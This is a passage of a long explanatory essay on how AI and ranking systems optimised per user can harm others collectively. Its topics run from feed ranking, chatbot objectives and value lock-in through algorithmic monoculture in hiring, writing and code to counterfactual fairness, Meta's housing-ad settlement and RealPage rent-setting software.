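The engagement results are relevant to the rival explanation that companies overlook harms because addressing them would cost money. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in the time people spent on X or how often they shared posts. In the larger experiment, people spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month test in which a feed that gave less weight to toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. So lost engagement doesn't fully explain why a company would keep a divisive feed. However, time on a computer is not the same as profit. Users also reported worse experiences with two of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, one that challenged political stereotypes and the one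 that added news.

### A longer horizon or a wider scope

Chatbot developers have published far less evidence of this kind, and recent critiques of their objectives rely mostly on argument. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. They divide the problem into three choices: when to measure success, whose interests to count, and what role the assistant should play. On the second, they argue that nearly all commercial optimisation uses per-user measures, while effects on the population get attention only afterwards, if at all. They support this with examples and citations, but not a count of what companies measure.

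Most of their practical proposals concern the time horizon. They suggest follow-up surveys, established questionnaires on life satisfaction, and training on whole conversations or longer sequences. Some may object that such measurement would be noisy and intrusive, but they reply that companies already shape people's lives using measures such as engagement, which nobody audits for their effect on those lives. They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users should choose the mode, see why the assistant disagrees with them, and be able to overrule it.

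An optional mode is well suited to preventing harms to the person who chooses it, but less suited to preventing harms to other people. Suppose all 100 drivers are using the bridge, and 20 of them choose a considerate mode that sends them to the ring road. The trip over the bridge now takes the other 80 drivers 48 minutes, and the average for all 100 falls from 60 minutes to 50.4. But the 20 who chose the mode gain nothing, because their trip still takes 60 minutes, and any one of them could save 11.4 minutes by leaving the mode.

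In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to mean a focus on immediate preferences at the expense of later consequences. They review its possible effects on thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of identity, for individuals and for society. For example, someone who gets AI help with every difficult task may lose skills, and a society of such people may add less to shared knowledge. They don't present training objectives as the only cause, and they acknowledge that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to particular model behaviours. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually declined while they used AI, but many of their claims about society are warnings about what might happen.

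The history of recommendation algorithms shows why measuring outcomes over a longer period may not be enough. Companies that had optimised for clicks moved to longer-term measures, but they often chose user retention, which can accompany addiction or weaker relationships. Even a perfect long-term measure of one person's welfare would leave out effects on other people. For example, an assistant that minimised its user's travel time over ten years would still recommend the bridge every morning, regardless of any delay to other drivers.

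The mathematical model in Google DeepMind's *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes it possible to separate the two problems. Each simulated person has values V and a personal assistant that holds an estimate M of those values. Social conditions change, so the values that suit them, E, change too. At each step, the assistant's estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards its user's values. The user's values move a fraction α towards the assistant's estimate and a fraction w towards E. Neighbours and random exploration also influence the user's values.

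The assistant's estimate is always somewhat out of date, so its influence pulls users back towards their earlier values. If conditions change at a steady speed v and everybody has the same values, the equations imply that people trail behind by

(v/w) · (1 + α/λ)

Without an assistant, α is zero and the gap is v/w. With an α of 0.2 and a λ of 0.05, the gap is five times as large. But people's use of the assistant depends only on how closely its estimate matches their current values, so they may keep trusting it while both the estimate and their values fall behind.

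Tomašev and colleagues describe the danger, which they call "value lock-in", as a risk to individuals and groups. In this simplified case, everyone has the same values, so the influence of neighbours cancels out and a single isolated user would fall just as far behind. Each user in the population therefore suffers the same delayed harm, which a better long-term measure could detect. In the model, strong social influence can also erase differences between subcultures, a loss that one person's record would not show. These results all follow from assumed rules of influence, and the strength of that influence in real life would have to be measured in experiments.

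Some of the disagreement comes from using "alignment" for different goals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish a system that reliably does what people want from one that avoids creating or worsening harmful trends in society. The assistant that sends everyone over the bridge does very well by the first standard and badly by the second. A tester can assess the first by examining the model's behaviour on a task, but has to look at the system in actual use to assess the second.

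### Raters and written principles

Defenders of current methods can reply that r(x, y) need not represent what the user wants. Raters can follow instructions to consider other people, and developers can write principles for the model itself, as both leading American chatbot developers do.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is the company's public account of how its models should behave. One aim in the 2025 version is to prevent serious harm to users "or others". In that version, OpenAI also wants its models to serve users and developers safely and well, and to further its mission of making sure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence.

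Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. Lawfare reports that Anthropic released it on 21 January 2026 and that the values in it take precedence over other instructions from the company or a user. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid harming people outside the conversation and to help preserve important structures in society. The constitution also notes that all copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so their choices are highly correlated and their mistakes can compound. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and ask which way of responding would be best overall.

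This exercise goes beyond judging one user's answer in isolation. It can justify refusing a dangerous request even if only one sender in a million would misuse the reply. But how well it handles spillovers depends on which policies the model considers. Drivers average 60 minutes whether the model advises all 100 of them to take the bridge or all of them to take the ring road. Only a policy that gives different answers to the same question lowers the average to 45. A model could do this by choosing at random, but it would need to know, or guess, how busy each road is and how many drivers use other assistants.

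In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges answers against written principles, which reduces the need for human ratings. Denton and colleagues object that such methods still generally examine isolated outputs. If so, a principle about society can lower the score of an answer that is visibly harmful, including one that would harm a non-user, but the judging model has no information that a harmless essay topic has already gone to a thousand other students. Developers could supply that information, and the score would then depend on m.

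They may also have good reasons not to let a model act on such information by itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. Models should follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. A driver could reasonably complain if an assistant recommended the slower road to benefit strangers without saying so. A city government could get the same even split by charging a toll, which drivers can see and voters can contest.

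This division of responsibility is reasonable, but people inside or outside the company then have to look for the effects that the model is not supposed to manage. In the drivers' case, they would record the average journey before and after the roll-out, and give somebody the authority to change the assistant if the average got worse.

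## When many users get similar answers or decisions

A company needs to measure many outputs together to catch an effect like the crowded bridge. Homogenisation is the clearest test of whether doing so adds anything to scoring each decision separately.

Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects qualified applicants with probability 0.1. If the employers' errors are independent, all ten reject this person with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and give it the same application, they all make the same decision, so the probability that all ten reject this person is 0.1.

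Someone who audited the employers one at a time would find them 90 per cent accurate whether they made independent errors or shared a model. The total number of mistakes wouldn't reveal the difference either. If 1,000 qualified people apply to all ten employers, the expected number of wrongful rejections is 1,000 out of 10,000 decisions in both cases. With independent errors, about 650 people are wrongly rejected at least once, and almost certainly nobody is rejected by all ten employers. With the shared model, about 100 people are rejected by all ten and the rest by none.

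### A better algorithm and worse hires

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. People who worried about it had mostly feared that conditions would change and every lender or employer would make the same mistake at once, much as a region that plants a single crop can lose its whole harvest to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when conditions don't change.

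In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

A small example shows what can happen. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The correct ranking is the most likely one, and each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 if a human evaluator made it, or by 0.46 if the algorithm did. (Statisticians call this a Mallows model.) The human evaluators then put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent. The average value of a firm's hire is as follows:

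| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm hires better people with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. The average value of their hires then falls from 62.1 to 61.8. One reason is that a firm with a better list is more likely to take the best candidate before its rival can. Another is that when both firms use the same list, the second takes the next name without a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates.

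Like the drivers on the bridge, both firms follow good advice and end up worse off. But the loss is small, and it occurs only because the algorithm is barely better than the people it replaces. If the algorithm's factor were 0.44 instead of 0.46, both firms would gain by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms can take shared advice, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

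### Counting the people everyone rejects

Welfare in these models means the quality of the firms' hires, so a rejected applicant's loss doesn't enter into it. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure that starts from the applicant:

H = P(all k decision-makers fail the same person) / (f₁ · f₂ · … · f_k)

Here f_i is the share of people whom decision-maker i fails. If H is 1, shared failures are as common as they would be if the decision-makers erred independently. Two employers who share a model with an error rate of 0.1 have an H of 0.1/0.01, or 10.

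Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data raises H by training models to predict several things about the same people. In US census data, for example, the models predicted whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. Some sets of models learned from the same records, and others from separate records from the same source. Their error rates were nearly identical, but the models with shared records generally made errors on the same people more often. The effect was much weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so an audit that compared error rates by race could have missed it.

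Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable results. In one test, models had to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained only on those photographs had more failures in common than models built on CLIP, which had already been trained on a much larger collection of images and text. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that this broader training kept the CLIP-based models from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. We therefore can't predict whether two companies will reject the same people just from knowing that they use the same base model.

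H can also be high when decision-makers share nothing. Suppose half of all qualified applicants have conventional CVs and half have unusual ones. Each employer wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second, so the overall error rate is still 10 per cent. Two employers who judge each CV independently will both reject (0.02² + 0.18²)/2 = 1.64 per cent of qualified applicants, so H is 1.64. For ten such employers, H is about 180.

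Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that this problem affects published estimates of how much language models agree. They reanalysed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and those of 451 models to a harder set. Earlier researchers had found that the models agreed much more than their accuracy alone would predict. When Jo and colleagues also allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than predicted.

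However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample shares a blind spot, the questions it affects will simply look hard. Jo and colleagues found hardly any excess agreement when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but it appeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

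The baseline matters most to someone who wants to know why decisions agree, or whether using different models would help. An applicant whom everyone rejects has the same problem whatever the reason, so the useful number for them is the numerator, which needs no baseline. Ten independent employers with an H of 180 would all reject about two qualified applicants in a hundred million, whereas the ten who share a model would all reject the same one in ten.

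*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) provides evidence from real employers. It tracks the same applicants across several companies that screened them with models from the vendor pymetrics. More applicants were rejected by every company they applied to than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Some companies used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was automatically rejected by the other. An applicant would have to send 25 applications to keep the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

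The researchers compared their results with an earlier study of 83,000 applications sent to 108 large American firms. The assumption that those firms decided independently predicted very accurately how often applicants were rejected everywhere. This suggests that the pattern is new with algorithmic hiring, but applications that researchers write for a study probably vary less in quality than those of real job seekers. Some of the agreement in the pymetrics data may therefore reflect real differences between applicants, although such differences can't explain the cases in which two companies used the same model.

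### A defence of monoculture

The example of the ten employers assumes that employers hire everyone their models approve. Practically all 1,000 qualified people would then get a job if the models' errors were independent, but only about 900 would if the employers shared a model. The first case therefore has about 100 more jobs than the second. If there are 900 jobs in both cases, 100 qualified people will go without one whichever models the employers use.

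This is the main reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026; Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper). They add that a candidate rejected by one firm need not be rejected by all, even if every firm uses the same ranking, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list. The number of vacancies is a structural cause, and critics who reason from the chance of ten rejections have left it out of their model.

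Monoculture could still change who is rejected. One worry is that a single biased algorithm could shut out a whole social group, whereas 90 different algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can miss out even if no one ranks them last. If every firm ranks a candidate second and has one job to fill, that candidate may not get a job. They find that using one algorithm instead of many can raise the risk to groups, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what one assumes about the algorithms' biases. A single algorithm is also easier to check for discrimination.

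Another worry is that the same people will be left out every year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top choice. A and C get jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire the same two people and B is still out of work. If the firms had shared a ranking, reversing it would have given the bottom candidate a job. The example shows only that using different algorithms doesn't guarantee turnover. It doesn't show how often this happens in real markets, and Hedden and Raghavan offer models and simulations rather than employment records.

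Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether monoculture gives people too little control over their prospects, or too much. If every firm uses the same score, applicants can't learn from a rejection and do better at the next firm. But if firms use many algorithms, people with the means to send many applications have an advantage. Applicants may also all be tempted to game the same test under a single algorithm, although those facing many tests might pick one and game that. They conclude that these considerations don't clearly favour either system.

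Hedden and Raghavan take objections about information more seriously. Ten independent assessments of a candidate contain more information than one, and a market with a single algorithm has only one. In their simulations of 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate of the same quality. Firms that shared the average of all the independent estimates did best. Monoculture can therefore be more accurate than variety if somebody pools the information first. A vendor would then have to collect the judgements it was supposed to replace, and Hedden and Raghavan admit that pooling may not be practical.

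The objection they find most compelling concerns people whom an algorithm never gives a chance. If the first few recruiters scroll past a profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it, and nobody finds out whether the candidate was good. Several platforms that learn separately are less likely to all miss the same person. Their simulations support this, though most of a single platform's disadvantage again disappears when the initial information is pooled. Large platforms also deliberately show some less promising results as experiments.

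The argument from a fixed number of jobs is convincing for jobs, but it doesn't apply to everything people need. If a patient consults three hospitals that all read scans with the same model, all three will miss a tumour that the model misses. A correct second reading would not have taken anything away from another patient. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Even in hiring, their reply is about who gets a job, whereas the pymetrics data are about who passes a screening stage, so neither refutes the other.

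### Stories and code

Writing has no fixed number of places either, so one person's original story doesn't stop anyone else from writing one. In an online experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers access to story ideas from a language model and left others to work alone. 600 readers then made 3,519 evaluations of the 293 stories. The paper, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, reports that readers found the stories written with access to AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But these stories were also more similar to one another.

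According to the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*, writers who learn that readers prefer their AI-inspired stories have a reason to use AI more, which may reduce variety further. In other early research, Moon, Green and Kushlev found in 2024 that essays by people added two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as essays by GPT-4, according to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026).

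It is less clear whether people's ideas are converging or only their wording. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied this in computer code, where ideas and wording are easier to separate. He collected 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. Many of the programs set a random seed, an arbitrary number that makes the results repeatable. Programmers had long liked to use 42, the answer to the ultimate question in a comic novel by Douglas Adams. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 to 92 per cent by May 2026.

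Burtch then compared the programs within each contest in two ways. He counted shared fragments of text, such as variable names, and he used a model that places programs close together if they take a similar approach, even when the code looks different. After ChatGPT's release, the programs' text became more alike, but he found no significant change in how similar their approaches were. The convergence was greatest in routine tasks such as loading data and drawing charts, and did not extend to the choice of machine-learning algorithm.

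His explanation is that people decide for themselves what they care about and leave the rest to the assistant. Contestants who want to win will think hard about their method, but few care about the seed. If he is right, their approaches could also converge once they begin to delegate those too. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) similarly treats homogenisation as depending on which stages of the work people do themselves.

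The result for approach is less certain than the result for text, because the data are compatible with a monthly decline as large as the one Burtch found for text. Contests with more AI-written code also had somewhat less varied approaches by one of his two measures, though the association was about half as strong as for text. Kaggle also rewards contestants for beating one another, which gives them a reason to try something different. Students writing essays may not have that reason.

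Some convergence is useful, since conventional code and plain prose are easier to read. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, use a mathematical model to ask when it goes too far. Each author has a preferred style r but moves a fraction λ of the way towards the style q of a shared language model, and so ends up at

(1 − λ)·r + λ·q

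If λ is 0.7 for everybody, only 30 per cent of the original difference between any two authors remains. Retraining the language model on what the authors write changes q but doesn't restore the lost differences. Personalised models can preserve some of them. When authors choose λ for themselves in Thejaswi and colleagues' model, they may conform more than is best for the group, because they benefit from clear, conventional prose but ignore the value that their distinctive style has for others. A per-user objective omits this kind of spillover, although nobody has yet measured its size.

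### Asking models to differ

Telling a model that its answer should differ from other people's does not reliably prevent similar answers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this with people and 16 language models. They asked questions with many valid answers, such as naming a city, and rewarded some participants for matching a partner's answer and others for giving a different one. When the aim was to match, two copies of the same model agreed 72 per cent of the time, and two people agreed 31 per cent of the time. When the aim was to differ, the copies still agreed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for people.

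The models' written reasoning showed that they often understood the task and looked for an obscure answer. But two copies that reason in the same way may well arrive at the same obscure city. The models did better when Ballestero and colleagues told them to write a long list and pick from it at random, or when a setting made their output more random. Pairing different models also helped. None of these changes made the models as good as people at giving different answers. An assistant that had to split drivers between the bridge and the ring road would face the same difficulty.

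Giving the models better information may work where instructions don't. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents each chose among 20 haulage companies every day for a month. On the first day, as many as 76 per cent of the requests went to one company, which could not carry all the loads. Using models from three different developers had no clear effect. Showing each agent how much capacity the companies had left reduced the concentration by a third and doubled the benefit to the agents' clients. Each agent still chose for its own client, but it now had some information about what the others had done.

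Information about the user can also help. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates research teams that receive advice from an AI system. Recommending one best practice to every team was useful only if the problem could be split into nearly separate parts and the teams relied on the system moderately. Otherwise, the teams settled too early on similar solutions. Choosing at random among several good recommendations also helped only when the problem could be split this way. Advice that took account of each team's other decisions helped much more widely. Variety was then a by-product of giving each team better advice, so the interests of the individual teams and the group did not conflict.

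### Training models to fail on different people

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) shift the focus of training from a single model to a set of k models. They judge the set by its joint error, the probability that all k models get the same case wrong, while still requiring each model to be accurate. They prove what certain training procedures can guarantee for yes-or-no decisions, but leave an objective that directly penalises shared mistakes to future work.

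The simplest procedure is to train each model on its own sample of data. If a model trained on one sample gets a particular applicant wrong with probability q, then k models trained on separate samples all get that applicant wrong with probability qᵏ. With ten models and a q of 0.1, this probability is one in ten billion, the same as for the independent employers. Ten samples require ten times as much data. If the amount of data is fixed, each model has to learn from a smaller share, which usually makes it less accurate. Even so, Cohen and colleagues show that in some settings two models trained on separate halves of the data make fewer joint errors than two copies of one model trained on all of it.

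A second procedure trains all the models on the same data but with different random seeds. This works if the mistakes come from chance within the training process, and Cohen and colleagues give a condition under which they do. An algorithm is replicable if, with its seed held fixed, it nearly always gives the same result on a new sample. If ρ is the probability that the results differ, and q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples the joint error is no more than

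(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

For ten models with a q of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.01, that is about six in a million. But the guarantee covers only 90 per cent of samples. Raising this to 99 per cent requires reducing ρ a hundredfold. Because the data required grows roughly with 1/ρ², that would take about 10,000 times as much data. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate samples unless somebody needs replicability for another reason.

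Changing the seeds or the objective cannot make up for missing data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background that a model can learn to recognise only from an example. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such person, and all ten models trained on it may reject everyone with that background. The developer would need about 4,600 records to bring that chance below 1 per cent. Later training may also fail to remove a blind spot that all ten models inherit from one pretrained model.

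Changing the unit of analysis therefore lets developers measure the missed harm fully but remedy it only partly. A score for joint error distinguishes the ten employers that share a model from the ten whose errors are independent, which an average of single decisions cannot do. Training can then reduce the joint error if the developer has enough varied data. But if the employers have only 900 jobs for 1,000 qualified people, 100 of them will still be without work even with ten different models, unless more jobs open.

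## Housing adverts, rents and policing: institutional causes inside the data

The 900 vacancies are easy to count, but other structural causes are harder to see because they look like facts about people or places by the time they reach a learned system. For example, a bank's loan refusals in one decade appear in the data as low savings in the next, and a police force's patrols appear as a district's crime figures.

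Developers often look for such effects by asking whether a system would have treated a person differently if that person were of another race. Law and sociology professor Issa Kohler-Hausmann and philosopher Lily Hu argue that the usual way of answering this question rests on a mistake about what race is.

### Changing race and nothing else

In an experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more interview calls than those with Black-sounding names. Most readers conclude that race caused the difference, since nothing else changed.

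Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects that the usual causal reasoning about race treats it as a removable label on an otherwise identical person. If racial categories grew out of slavery, immigration law and segregated housing, they also shape what an employer reads into the rest of an applicant's CV. Some statisticians raise a different objection, that race can't be a cause because nobody can change a person's race to see what happens. She thinks this misses the real difficulty, since researchers can put an invented name on a CV instead.

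She applies the argument to neighbourhoods too. In Chicago in 1940, federal officials refused to insure mortgages where most Black residents lived. An economist looking for two districts that were identical except for the race of their residents would therefore need a Black district with the same access to credit as a white one, which would have been very unusual.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the point about causal diagrams. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones. Within departments the gap vanished, because women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. A statistician might write

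D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

where S is the applicant's sex, D the department and A the decision. Changing S in the second equation while holding D fixed gives the "direct effect" of sex. This works only if the equations are modular, meaning that somebody could in principle change one without disturbing the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of the things sex supposedly causes are part of what sex means as a social status. If expectations about suitable subjects for women are among them, the first equation describes part of the category and not a separate effect of it.

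### What defenders of counterfactual fairness reply

This criticism fits a crude test in which a developer changes the entry for race and leaves the rest of the record alone. It fits less well the criterion that Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). By that criterion, a decision Ŷ is fair to a person with features x and race a if, for every other race a′ and every possible decision y,

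P( Ŷ_a(U) = y | x, a ) = P( Ŷ_a′(U) = y | x, a )

U stands for background factors that race does not influence. The left side is the probability of the decision given the person's actual race, and the right side is the probability if the same person had been race a′. Changing race in this calculation also changes every feature that the modeller believes race affects.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with savings of at least $30,000, and a Black applicant has $20,000. If the developer tests the rule by changing only the applicant's race, the lender still refuses the loan, so the rule passes this crude test. Now suppose the developer estimates that past exclusion from home ownership cost a family like this one $15,000. If the test also adds that amount to the applicant's savings, the applicant has $35,000 and gets the loan, so the rule fails. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) describes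 this second approach as "fairness given the difference".

Kusner and colleagues tested their criterion on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. Deleting race and sex did not satisfy it, because entrance exam scores and earlier grades still reflected them. They then predicted grades from an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. This satisfied the criterion and raised the typical error only from 0.873 to 0.929. But the result is fair only if the assumed model is right, and they concede that such assumptions are generally impossible to falsify, even with experimental data.

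Letting other features change with race answers the objection that everything else stays fixed, but not the objection about modularity, because race and the things that make it up are still separate items in one diagram. The best reply is in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, by Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), which uses two models. If a bird pecks at anything red, one model has only "red" and "blue" as causes, and the other has exact shades such as crimson and cyan. Turning a red object blue always changes its shade, but this isn't a problem as long as every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on the bird. Mossé and colleagues treat race as a summary of things such as appearance, ancestry, name and schooling, much as "red" summarizes a set of shades. In their account, race causes worse treatment if a change in race, made by changing some of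 those things, changes the treatment.

Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a CV may not have the same effect as changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, even though both changes can suggest that the applicant is Black. Someone therefore has to decide which changes count and how much, and Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a moral decision.

Their reply answers the objection to the mathematics, but a developer can still attribute an effect to the wrong cause. In the lending example, the model shows savings as an effect of the applicant's race, although lenders caused the loss. If they had lent to everyone, the applicant's race would be the same but would not have affected savings. Mossé and colleagues can represent this because they separate the effects of a person's membership of a group from the effects of the norms that define the group. A developer who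 models only membership will still treat the bank's history as a fact about the applicant.

### Who sees a housing advert

Each time Facebook has room for an advert on somebody's screen, its owner, Meta, runs an auction. The agents are the advertisers, the users and Meta, whose software usually bids on the advertisers' behalf. An advert's score is

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

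where the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The target is therefore one user's response, and the formula leaves out who else has seen the advert.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, exposed the result by buying adverts on Facebook. They advertised homes in North Carolina to the same audiences, at the same time and with the same bidding strategy. Because Facebook doesn't report users' race, they built the audiences from voter records in a way that let them infer race from location. The viewers of an advert for luxury rentals were about 27 per cent white, while those of an advert for cheap houses to buy were 49 per cent white, and the rest were Black. A plain advert linking to Google had an audience much like that of the luxury rentals, so the delivery of the advert for cheap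 houses was unusual. Ali and colleagues don't claim that other housing adverts would show the same pattern.

They also looked for the mechanism. In one test, they uploaded stereotypically male and female pictures that were 98 per cent transparent, so people saw a blank square. Among all American users, the audience for the "male" blanks was about 60 per cent men, and for the "female" ones about 45 per cent. Viewers couldn't have reacted to the difference, so software had probably classified the pictures first. In another test, only the budget varied. The adverts with the smallest budgets reached audiences that were over 55 per cent men, and those with the largest reached audiences that were under 45 per cent men, apparently because other advertisers bid more for women's attention.

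The budget result emerges from the combined bids of many advertisers. Predicted clicks could introduce a structural cause. If past users clicked on homes in districts where estate agents would take them and banks would lend, software trained on those clicks would treat the limits set by agents and banks as users' personal interests. The experiments establish the skew but can't show whether those limits contributed to it.

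In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the same day. The terms appear on the Justice Department's page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the act allowed, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing adverts. According to Reuters (2022), it denied wrongdoing. The system measures

V = ½ · Σ_g | e_g − d_g |

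Here d_g is group g's share of an advert's impressions (the times it appeared on a screen), and the baseline, e_g, is the group's share of all the adverts that eligible users received in the previous 30 days. If men and women each make up half of the baseline but men receive 40 per cent of the advert's impressions, V is 0.1. Meta had to keep V at or below 0.1 by sex for 91.7 per cent of housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, and by estimated race for 81 per cent of them.

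The settlement thus changed the unit from one user's response to an advert's whole audience. In January 2023 the Justice Department concluded that the system would substantially reduce the differences, and independent tests support this. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical adverts for things other than housing, such as golf and insurance, and labelled one advert in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, they estimated that racial variance was above 10 per cent with the system off and below 10 per cent with it on.

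Imana and colleagues found that adverts delivered with Meta's system reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average than adverts without it, and cost 12.02 per cent more per person reached. In four of six pairs that used a hair-product advert, both of the groups they compared saw less of the advert with the system. They blame Meta's design, because an alternative that split the budget between groups reached more people in every group at lower cost.

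They also found gaps in the measure. It counts impressions rather than people, so an advert that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times gets a perfect score of zero. It also gives every advert equal weight, so Meta could meet the target for race while leaving out the largest 19 per cent of adverts. In the sample of political adverts they used as a stand-in, the largest 19 per cent account for 79 per cent of impressions. They do not show that Meta left these adverts out. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, checked Meta's sampling and calculations, but it worked from totals that Meta supplied and ran no test adverts.

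The measure also takes existing segregation as given. Its baseline is the audience the advertiser chose, so an advert aimed at a mostly white area can score zero while hardly any Black users see it. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, which works partly because Americans of different races live in different places.

Anyone could have predicted from the auction formula that it would ignore the mix of an advert's audience, or from Meta's business model, since Meta has reason to show people what they will click on. Evidence from job and credit adverts helps to separate these two explanations. Meta voluntarily extended the system to those adverts, for which the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled their hair-product advert as a job or credit advert, racial variance stayed above 10 per cent, about as high as without the system. Meta already had the population-level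 measure and the software to act on it, so the choice of units can't explain the weak result. Legal pressure, which applied only to housing, is a better explanation, though the test used a single advert on three audiences. Court oversight of the housing system was due to end in June 2026.

### Rents set by shared software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The agents are the landlords and the software, and the target is the income from each client's building. In October 2022 ProPublica reported that the software drew on private data from competing landlords. Tenants sued, and in August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states did too. They alleged that landlords shared data on rents and vacancies through RealPage and used its recommendations to raise rents together. RealPage denied this and said that its software sometimes recommended lower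 rents and that clients were free to reject its recommendations.

An example shows why coordination between landlords would matter. Two similar buildings compete for tenants. Each $100 that one building adds to its monthly rent loses it seven tenants, two of whom go to the other building. At $1,500, each building lets 105 flats and takes $157,500 a month. A landlord who raises the rent to $1,600 alone lets 98 flats and takes $156,800, so neither landlord gains by raising the rent alone. If both charge $1,600, each lets 100 flats and takes $160,000. Their joint income is highest when both charge $1,800. The two buildings then house 30 fewer households than at $1,500, and each remaining household pays $300 more a month.

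A landlord who takes the rival's rent as given stops at $1,500, and rents go higher only when somebody considers both landlords' income together. Scoring each landlord's income separately therefore protects tenants, even though the score leaves them out. On the crowded bridge, advice hurt other users by ignoring them, whereas here taking account of other clients hurts tenants, who are not clients. But even software that scores each building separately could learn to overcharge if it raised both rents at once, because each building's income would go up.

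Landlords would not need a common supplier for this to happen, either. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) lists tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without an agreement, among the risks of using AI agents in electricity markets.

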